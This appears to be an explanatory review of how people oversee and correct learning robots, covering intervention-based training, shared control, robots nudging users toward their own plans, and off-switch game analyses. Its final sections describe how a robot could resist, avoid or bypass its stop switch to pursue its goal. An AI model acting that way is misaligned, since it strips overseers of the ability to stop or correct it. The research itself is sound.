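In DAgger's basic form, the expert indicates the right action, but the robot carries out its own. In another version, software chooses at random at each step whether to carry out the expert's action or the robot's. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people do badly under both arrangements. A driver steers partly by noticing how the car responds. If the car doesn't respond to the wheel, or responds only some of the time, the driver experiences something like a delay and may overcorrect, and the robot then learns from the overcorrections.

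In human-gated DAgger, the robot acts until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes full control, brings the robot back to safety and returns control when they choose. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board. The policy trained by copying had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers say there were too few drives for these differences to be statistically meaningful.

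The takeovers also showed when the robot was likely to fail. Its policy was an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same job, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. They used the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, the car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

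HG-DAgger relies on the person to keep the robot safe during training. Kelly and colleagues note that it is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly. It also requires someone to watch the robot all the time, which becomes impractical when one person supervises many robots.

### When the robot decides to ask

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead calls the person when its situation is novel or risky, so the person can do something else until then.

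The software estimates how novel a situation is by comparing the movements proposed by several neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the human data. The proposals are nearly the same in familiar situations but differ more in situations where there is little data. The software calculates the variance between the proposals for each part of the movement, such as the gripper's height, and averages the results.

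Familiar situations can also go wrong. The bowl robot has seen hundreds of handovers, but a handover leaves little room for error. ThriftyDAgger therefore trains another network to estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task from where it is, with a discount for success that comes later:

risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

This estimate is only reliable in situations like those in its training data, which is why the method needs the novelty measure as well.

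The user sets a budget, the share of steps at which they are willing to be interrupted, and the software uses it to set thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1%, it sets the novelty threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has already been in exceed it, and it sets the risk threshold the same way. Because either one can trigger a call, the total can reach almost 2%. In one test, the robot called the user because of novelty at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%.

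The conditions for handing control back to the robot are stricter. The robot's proposed movement must be close to the person's, and its risk must be below the median for situations it has been in, even if it called for help because its risk was in the top 1%. If one risk threshold governed both handovers, control could switch back and forth every few steps.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Working alone after training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for copying. Without either the novelty measure or the risk measure, it succeeded in 49. They also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs. In 15 attempts, copying never succeeded, HG-DAgger succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger succeeded 12 times. With a person on call, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both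 succeeded in all 15.

### What a takeover costs the person

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the delay from switching control to the person and back, and I is the number of steps of help per takeover. Suppose switching takes 5 steps. Four takeovers with 20 steps of help each cost 4 × (5 + 20) = 100 steps. Ten takeovers with 5 steps of help cost 10 × (5 + 5) = 100 as well, though the person gives 80 steps of help in the first case and only 50 in the second. If switching takes 20 steps, perhaps because the person has to put down other work and study the scene, the totals are 160 and 250. Fewer, longer takeovers are then clearly better.

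ThriftyDAgger is designed for settings where switching control between the robot and a person is slow. In the ring task, it averaged 0.88 takeovers and 44 steps of help per successful training run, while HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 takeovers and 20 steps. The burden on the person is the number of takeovers times the delay per takeover, plus the steps of help. With a 5-step delay, the burden is about 48 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 28 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if the delay is longer than about 38 steps. But this formula leaves out the time spent watching the robot, and HG-DAgger requires constant monitoring.

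A user study gives a better idea of what monitoring costs. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the methods in which the robot asks for help, they also played a card game of finding matching pairs, which they had to pause whenever a robot called. With HG-DAgger there was no card game, because they had to watch all three robots. The study also included two older methods. SafeDAgger calls whenever the robot's movement would probably differ from the person's, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for handing back control. The averages per session were:

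| Method | Takeovers | Steps of help | Ring tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs in their card game. People also reported less frustration and mental load than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they got barely more than half as much done as with ThriftyDAgger, even though they gave the robots their full attention. However, only ten people took part, and the sessions lasted just 350 steps, which is too short to show whether people would still respond well to a robot's call after a whole day.

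### Training VLAs on corrections

In 2025 and 2026, developers began to use takeovers to train VLAs, usually along with the robot's own attempts. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task many times, and in some attempts an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes. People label each attempt as a success or failure. A separate network learns from these labels to predict how far the robot is from finishing. Its predictions are used to judge whether each action left the robot better off than expected. The VLA then trains on all the actions, each with a text label that marks it as positive or negative. When the robot works, the VLA is always given the positive label.

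RECAP marks every human correction as positive, which assumes that operators correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently, that taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and let the robot refine the details through its own practice.

In two rounds of training, a robot practised folding, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes. Each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human takeovers. Afterwards, the robot folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts, and its output per hour had doubled. Robots trained this way also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

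Other developers have used corrections to train whole fleets. In *SOP* (2026), robots send data from their own attempts and from human takeovers to a central computer, which trains one shared VLA and sends back updates, typically within seconds or tens of seconds. After training, robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. Operators stepped in when they thought it necessary. After four hours, the shared policy averaged 95%, with partial credit on longer tasks. HG-DAgger averaged 85%, and a policy trained only on demonstrations averaged 76%. On tea making, HG-DAgger scored 60%, slightly below the 64% for demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that human corrections are inconsistent and cover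 too few situations, whereas their method also learns from failed attempts.

A robot can learn from inconsistent corrections by working out which parts of them are reliable. For example, people correcting a grip might all lower the gripper to the same height but approach from different sides. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how much corrections vary in each direction. It then makes the robot follow the corrections closely only in the directions where they agree. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for the next best method, and needed the fewest takeovers on all three of its real-world tasks.

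*OopsieRecover* (2026) helps robots learn more from each correction by having the person describe it in words. A vision-language model uses the description to propose a rule and when it applies, such as not tilting a mug while putting it down. With only five to eight corrections per task, the robots' average progress through real-world tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%.

### Each correction makes the next less likely

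In all of these methods, people help the robot so that it will need less help later. Kelly and colleagues saw this happen within a single experiment, when their last round of training produced fewer human actions than planned because the car now stayed out of trouble by itself. When a robot needs fewer takeovers, its owner may let the supervisor look after more robots or stop watching. The robot's autonomy then rises without anyone having considered whether it should.

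*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that first learn from human demonstrations and HG-DAgger takeovers, then keep learning without takeovers. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the shared policy more heavily on what the successful robots did in those moments. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Final success rates across five tasks were between 93.3% and 99.2%, in 120 trials per task on robots that had collected none of the training data.

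People still reset the scene and label each attempt as a success or failure, but they no longer demonstrate better movements. A supervisor who sees an arm swing too close to someone can take over, and the robot learns from the correction. But someone who only labels outcomes has to mark that attempt as a success if the phone ends up in its box, and the fleet may then copy the swing. Wang and colleagues, whose operators can still step in, also acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety during a task.

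The developers' main reason for wanting fewer takeovers is cost. *Learning from Fleet Experience* points out that a method that needs corrections also needs teleoperators available to watch and take control, and a company can't add them as easily as it adds robots. *HELP* (2026), which also proposes training robots on their own attempts, counts human supervision among the main expenses of real-world training, along with time and wear on the hardware. The first thing Amin and colleagues list for improvement is their system's reliance on people for labels, takeovers and resets. Quality is another reason, because a robot limited to imitating people can't become faster or steadier than they are. In one of Amin and colleagues' tests, a robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding in 97% of attempts, with no corrections during that training.

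These are good reasons, and other things being equal, a robot that rarely needs rescuing is safer than one that often does. But fewer takeovers don't prove that the robot has improved. The supervisor may have stopped watching closely, or the robot's risk estimates may have become too low. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that fewer interventions may save money but withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

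### Keeping a minimum of human involvement

None of these training methods sets a minimum burden on the person. ThriftyDAgger's stated aim is to match the person's actions as closely as possible while keeping the burden B below a limit, so zero burden would be ideal. It could still produce a minimum unintentionally, because its thresholds are relative to the robot's own history. If developers kept recalculating them and never changed the 1% budget, the robot would keep calling for help at about the same rate however good it became. Hoque and colleagues instead suggest lowering the budget once the robot is deployed.

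A fixed rate of calls would also be a poor minimum, because as the robot improved, more of the calls would be pointless and people would have less reason to take them seriously. It would be better to require some human involvement based on the possible harm, however confident the robot is. For instance, the owner of the bowl robot could require approval for every handover of a glass bowl. Training wouldn't remove that requirement, because it isn't part of what the robot learns.

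People would also need to watch some attempts chosen at random, because if they watch only when the robot asks for help, they never see the failures it doesn't recognise. Random checks give an unbiased estimate of how often a person would have stepped in. If a supervisor watches 300 random attempts and none needs a takeover, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

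Like R2-VLA's thresholds, this estimate is valid only until the next update, and a fleet that receives a new version every few minutes would never complete 300 attempts with any one version. Developers would have to keep each version unchanged while people check it, and separate training a new policy from releasing it to the robots. Gao and colleagues describe a similar separation. A new version has to pass validation before release, and release doesn't by itself put it in control of a robot.

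The cost would depend on the share of work people have to watch. For 96 robots running continuously, watching 1% of the time would take about one person at any moment, and 5% would take about five. Many companies could afford that, but the cost grows in proportion to the fleet, which is what the developers are trying to avoid. Someone other than the team whose job is to reduce takeovers would therefore probably need to set the minimum share.

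## What happens when a person and a robot share control and train together?

A person can share control with the robot instead of taking over completely. The person pushes a joystick, the robot's software computes a movement, and the robot's arm follows a mixture of the two.

*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces shared control to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the robot's movements to suit it. Robots of the time couldn't work reliably alone in space, and signal delays made direct control difficult. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about 20 years later, with a space robot experiment called ROTEX. Some researchers distinguish shared control from shared autonomy, but many use the terms interchangeably.

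Of the 195 recent papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 49 were about assistive robots, more than any other application. For example, someone who can't use their own arms might guide a robot arm to pick up a cup. A joystick usually moves in fewer ways than the arm does, so the arm is hard to steer without help.

### Combining two commands

The robot first has to infer what the person wants. Suppose a green bowl is on the left and a blue bowl is on the right, and the software initially treats them as equally likely goals. If people who want the green bowl are four times as likely to push left as people who want the blue one, a push to the left raises the probability of the green bowl from 50% to 80%. A second push raises it to 94%. Other systems learn to predict the goal from recorded data, such as where people look or how their muscles contract. These systems can be very accurate with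 enough data, but they struggle with goals that the data didn't include (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*).

The robot then proposes a movement, often a straight line to the inferred goal, and an arbitration rule combines it with the person's command. A common rule is a weighted sum:

final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × robot command

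The robot's share of control, α, runs from 0 (teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). It can be fixed, but many systems raise it as the software's estimate of the goal becomes more certain.

Another option is to set the robot's share by distance. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes an arm that people steer by looking where they want it to go. The robot's share of the direction, β, is

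β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − d)))

where d is the distance to the target or obstacle, x is the distance at which the robot's share reaches one half, and b sets how sharply the share rises. If x is 10 cm and b is 0.5, the robot has less than 1% of the control at 20 cm and 92% at 5 cm. The person therefore makes the large movements and the robot does most of the final approach, which needs the most precision.

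### When the robot has the wrong goal

Suppose the user wants the green bowl and pushes the joystick fully to the left, which asks for a speed of 10 cm per second. The software has wrongly inferred that they want the blue bowl, so it proposes 10 cm per second to the right. Counting movement to the right as positive, the weighted sum gives:

| α | Calculation | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6 | Moves left at 6 cm per second |
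| 0.5 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0 | Stays still |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = +6 | Moves right at 6 cm per second |

At 0.8, the arm moves away from the bowl the user wants, and the user can't correct it by pushing harder because the joystick is already at its limit. A distance rule has a similar weakness. If the user is only passing the blue bowl on the way to something else, but the software mistakes it for the target, the robot's share rises sharply as the arm gets close.

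Keeping α below 0.5 would prevent this reversal whenever the two commands have equal speeds. But it would also limit help for the people who need it most, such as those who control an arm through brain or muscle signals too imprecise to complete the task without a lot of correction. An alternative is to reduce α when the robot's judgment is likely to be less reliable. Hagenow and colleagues describe a system that returns control to the person as the quality of the robot's vision declines.

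Averaging can also go wrong when both commands are good. If the person steers left around a vase and the robot proposes going right, an equal blend heads straight for the vase. Newer methods avoid this by choosing between whole movements. Hagenow and colleagues describe one in which the person sketches a path, marks a point or nudges the arm, and the robot's policy favours learned movements that fit this input. This suits policies such as VLAs, which may have learned several ways to do the same task.

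### Losing the feeling of control

People can dislike a robot's help even when the robot has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick. The software always had the can as its target. The researchers tested values of α from 0 to 1 without telling participants which one was in use.

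As α rose, the arm tended to take a shorter path, but people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Psychologists call this feeling of changing events through one's own actions a sense of agency. Agency scores tended to be higher when paths were longer (a correlation of 0.52). But in some trials with a high α, the path was nearly the shortest possible and the agency score was still above neutral.

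One theory is that people compare what they expected to happen with what did happen, and feel less in control when the two differ. Collier and colleagues measured this difference as the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. For example, if the user pushes left, the robot proposes moving forward at the same speed, and the two commands are weighted equally (α = 0.5), the arm moves diagonally and the angle is 45 degrees. Agency scores tended to be lower when the angle was larger. A robot could therefore monitor the angle and reduce its share of control when the angle gets too large, although nobody has yet shown that this would preserve people's sense of agency.

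Participants then set α themselves with a dial. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, around 1 in 20% and at 0 in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials α never changed during the task, so this is weak evidence that people prefer an even split.

The software blended only the direction of movement, and the joystick set the speed. This was a useful safeguard because the arm stopped when the user let go, even with α at 1.

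The participants were mostly young people recruited through a university, and Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of an assistive arm with full autonomy over three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but users were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

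### Blocking only forbidden movements

A virtual fixture can limit a person's movements without inferring their goal. The software marks a region the robot may not enter and cancels only the part of a command that would take the robot into it.

Suppose the gripper has just reached the edge of the forbidden region, with a hot stove to its right. The user's command would move the gripper 8 cm per second to the right and 6 cm per second forward. The fixture cancels the movement to the right, so the gripper slides forward along the edge at 6 cm per second. If the user steers away from the stove, the fixture has no effect.

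This kind of fixture can't pull the arm towards the wrong bowl, but it depends on an accurate map. If someone moves a hot pan to the counter, the software has to detect the change and move the region. The operator may also have a good reason to enter the region, such as pulling a burning cloth off the stove. Hagenow and colleagues describe a more flexible system that measures the operator's attention and lets the robot pass closer to obstacles when the operator is concentrating.

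Other virtual fixtures guide the person along a preferred path. For instance, a surgical robot can steer a surgeon's needle towards a better stitch. The robot can guess wrong here too, since the path may be incorrect or the surgeon may want to change it. Some researchers have therefore designed fixtures that adjust when their guidance is wrong.

A person and a robot can also control different parts of a movement. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* gives the example of a robot that constrains the orientation of an object while the operator moves it. If the object is a full glass of water, the robot could keep it upright while the person decides where it goes. A mistake by the robot might spill the water but would not send the glass to the wrong place.

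### Swapping roles

People and robots can also practise together before they start work. Human teams sometimes train by swapping jobs, so that each member learns what the others do and need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with 36 people and an industrial robot. Each person placed screws in three positions, and the robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws before the robot drilled any, while others wanted it to drill each screw before they placed the next.

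The robot had to learn what the person would do and what the person wanted it to do. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The person places screws and the robot drills. The software counts what the person does in each situation and updates its estimate of what they will do next.
2. They swap roles. The person drills, and the robot places screws in the way it now expects the person to. Each time the person drills a screw, the software adds a fixed amount to the value of that action in that situation.
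3. The software uses both updates to calculate a new policy for the robot.

A comparison group kept the same roles throughout and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Their robot learned from these ratings with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both groups trained in a virtual environment, and the robot's initial policy deliberately clashed with each person's stated preference. They then did the task with a real robot. The average results were:

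| Measure | Swapped roles | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

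Simultaneous movement was 71% higher in the group that swapped roles with the robot than in the group that rated it. Nikolaidis and Shah also report that the group that swapped roles spent 41% less time waiting, but their averages give a decrease of 29%. The 41% figure is probably how much longer the other group waited. These comparisons cover only the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one, because the amount of waiting depends on how someone likes to do the task.

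The robot also became more certain about what the person would do next. Nikolaidis and Shah measured its uncertainty as entropy, which for a single choice is

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible action. If the robot considers two actions equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one of them a probability of 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, entropy fell significantly further in the group that swapped roles.

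Shah told MIT News that the improvement probably came from people adapting to the robot, because swapping roles helps them learn what it is likely to do. This is plausible, since some people in the rating group waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, and some stood back while it moved. But the robots in this group had also learned their partners' preferences less well, which made people wait too. Drilling a screw shows the robot exactly what to do, whereas a bad rating shows only that its last action was wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of the person's learning from that of the robot's.

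### Steering people towards the robot's plan

Cross-training teaches a robot to work the way its partner prefers, even if another way would be better. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door because its forward sensor can then detect the opening. A person who doesn't know this may try to turn the table the other way.

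The robot starts with its own plan and estimates the person's adaptability, which is the probability that the person will switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement. Suppose the robot considers five values equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the person refuses to switch, the robot rules out 1 and considers the low values more likely, so its average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. Once the robot has enough evidence that the person won't switch, it follows the person's plan.

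*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to a robot arm that people guide with a joystick. With the table, the robot has to reach agreement because the table won't move if the two push in opposite directions. With a joystick, only the robot's motors move the arm, so a robot designed purely to get the best result would ignore the user. The researchers therefore penalized the robot for disagreeing. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the other goal 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted up to 0.32 points. The extra point offset roughly three steps of disagreement, so the robot would do better to give in if it expected the person to resist for longer than that.

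In the table task, 69 people worked online with a simulated robot shown in videos, and all of them initially chose the worse plan. With mutual adaptation, 57% switched to the robot's plan, compared with 26% after cross-training. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave in.

In the joystick task, 51 people used a real robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. The researchers asked which bottle each person wanted to move first, then made the other bottle the better choice. With mutual adaptation, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's choice on their last attempt. When the robot followed the user, 2 of 17 changed their choice at any point. People trusted the robot more with mutual adaptation than when it always pursued its own goal. Trust didn't differ significantly between mutual adaptation and the robot that followed the user, but with groups this small,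 the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

One objection is that this method moves control from the person to the robot. More than half of the people in the joystick task followed the plan the robot favoured, and they still reported high trust in the robot. The method also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the better plan. If the robot is wrong, the most adaptable people will adopt its mistake, and they may include the supervisor who should have caught it.

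The reply is that the robot gives way to people who insist. The experiments give this some support. In a study of 43 people, those who kept to their own plan trusted the robot more after it adapted to them. In another study, 79% of the people who had insisted on their own plan in the table task did so again when they met the robot in a hallway. One participant said they had stood their ground because the robot "would eventually figure it out". People can therefore learn that the robot will give way if they resist.

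But the robot doesn't always give way in time. In simulations of the joystick task, a stubborn user sometimes started by pushing straight ahead, which fit either goal. By the time the robot had worked out that the user wouldn't change, it was already close to its own goal and carried on. In a pilot study of the table task, the person and robot kept switching to each other's plan in 23% of cases, and the robot mistook people's return to their original plan for a willingness to adapt. The researchers fixed this by having the robot consider the last three steps instead of just the last.

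In the study of 43 people, those who began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adopt its plan. A robot that yields to its partner therefore protects confident people much better than trusting novices, who most need protection from a faulty robot's mistakes.

A robot could instead display its reason for preferring a plan and let the person choose. In the table task, people saw a message when they and the robot had turned the table in different directions, but it didn't explain why the robot's direction was better. Designers could also raise the penalty for disagreement when a mistake would be serious, so that the robot gives way sooner. Neither change would help if the person's plan were dangerous. A virtual fixture would be more useful in that case.

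The method also treats a person's adaptability as fixed during a task. Emma van Zoelen's thesis, *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), found that people and machines usually settle into a strategy for a while and then change suddenly, often because of an event in the task. In one of van Zoelen's experiments, some participants could record strategies that worked so that the machine could reuse them. Their teams improved more over time than teams without this tool, though not in more complex situations. These participants also rated the collaboration more highly, but they began directing the machine instead of adapting with it, perhaps because people prefer to lead when they have a clear way to tell a machine what to do.

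### How much control people want at home

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot. One was fully autonomous, and one worked by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations. The other two were teleoperated, either by the user or by a professional working for another company. A statistical model of people's answers gave these estimates of their sense of agency, on a scale from 1 to 5:

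| Robot | Estimated sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user operates it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it works by itself | 2.5 |
| It is fully autonomous | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it | 1.4 |

An outsider's involvement lowered the score more than the robot's autonomy did. The fully autonomous robot scored low partly because its manufacturer had programmed it. If these answers are a good guide, people could give a robot a lot of autonomy and still feel in control, as long as they had taught it themselves.

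People wanted more control in riskier tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often chose to operate the robot themselves. Some preferred a professional to an autonomous robot for these tasks because they wanted a human involved. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous robot last.

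These preferences affect whether people will accept a robot, but they don't show which arrangement is safest. Some participants worried that they couldn't operate the robot well, and in Collier and colleagues' experiment the arm took longer paths when it gave people little or no help. For the child's snack, a robot that blocked any listed allergen might be safer than either full autonomy or unaided control. Yang and colleagues didn't offer shared control, so their results don't show how people would feel about such a compromise.

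All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, and 18 were women. They answered from descriptions and a short video, without using any of the robots. An older person who needs help every day might value independence from other people more than control over each movement.

### Small studies and short sessions

Many studies of shared control have even fewer participants. In Hagenow and colleagues' review, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers only demonstrated the system themselves or ran no user study. The median among the rest was 10. Some of the small studies used experts such as surgeons, whose experience makes the results more relevant but doesn't make up for the small sample. If one user in 20 had a dangerous conflict with a robot arm, a study of ten people would have about a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

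The review covers papers from 2020 to 2024 in two journals and one general robotics conference. It leaves out the specialist conference on human-robot interaction, where user studies may be larger. Even so, the field has few shared benchmarks, and researchers often invent their own tasks and measures, which makes it hard to tell whether one arbitration rule is better than another.

Most of the experiments also lasted less than an hour. If people learn to work around a robot's wrong guesses over a few weeks, as they may, short studies exaggerate the problem. People may also start to choose tasks that suit the robot. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that is good at making coffee but terrible at tea, whose owner settles for coffee more and more often. Finding out whether this happens would take months of observation in people's homes.

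## Can a robot be built to accept being stopped?

A stop button can fail because the robot's software interferes with it or because the robot's body is in a position where it can't stop safely. Neither is a serious problem for the bowl robot if its arms sit on a fixed base, because a switch can then cut the power without going through the software. Both problems are harder to solve in robots that plan ahead, keep learning while they work, or walk.

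### Why a robot might avoid the switch

A robot can resist being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose its software chooses the plan expected to put the most bowls in the basket. The robot can't move any bowls while it is off, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch scores higher than one that doesn't. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

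Rewarding the robot for being off doesn't solve this, because it might switch itself off without touching a bowl. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the work of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who asks for a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists several ways to try to make a robot accept being stopped. Designers can give being stopped the same value as carrying on, so that the robot is indifferent. They can prevent it from learning that anyone might stop it. They can make it prefer being off, so that it shuts down as soon as it becomes able to do damage. Or they can leave it uncertain about what people want, so that a press of the switch gives it useful information.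 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the last approach to give the robot a positive reason to keep the switch working.

### The off-switch game

In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

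Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. It estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 30% chance that they matter, in which case it is worth −20. If the owner always judges correctly, the average values are:

Act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
Wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better because the owner stops the robot only when the papers matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such an owner, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is even slightly unsure whether the papers matter.

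Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether or not the papers matter. The value of waiting becomes

0.7 × (1 − q) × 10 + 0.3 × q × (−20) = 7 − 13q

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which has a value of 1, only if q is below 6/13, or about 0.46. An owner who presses the switch at random gives the robot no information about the papers. In that case q is 0.5, and waiting is worth only 0.5.

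An owner who is wrong 40% of the time would still be worth waiting for in this example, which sounds reassuring. But the margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for someone who is always right | Error rate above which the robot should act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
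| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The robot's reason to wait therefore depends on its own uncertainty and on the person's competence. Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how reliably the person judges in each case.

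Sometimes a robot should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

Designers also can't secure obedience by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger reason to wait, but it was less useful because it was worse at choosing which action to propose. Its usefulness fell further when it had more possible actions, as a household robot would.

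### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even rare human errors can remove a robot's reason to wait for a person's answer. In one example, a digital assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking the room at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. But an answer can be misleading if the assistant mishears the user or the user is wrong about what they want. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

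One reply is that a robot with sensible beliefs is right to ignore a stop that is probably a mistake, as with the toddler. Neth accepts this but points out that it depends on the robot's beliefs being sensible. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to describe people's preferences correctly. If obedience depends on the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is probably just as hard. Neth's objection seems especially strong for robots that work near people, because ignoring a stop could injure someone, while an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few minutes.

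Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a robot can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

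| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by allowing the code on the new system and blocking it on the old one, for an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The user reasons perfectly but can't see which code the assistant has. A robot could be in a similar position if its grippers detected a bowl slipping and the supervisor's camera showed nothing wrong.

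If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always wait without any loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that letting it share only some of what it observed, or giving the person more information, can sometimes make the assistant wait less often.

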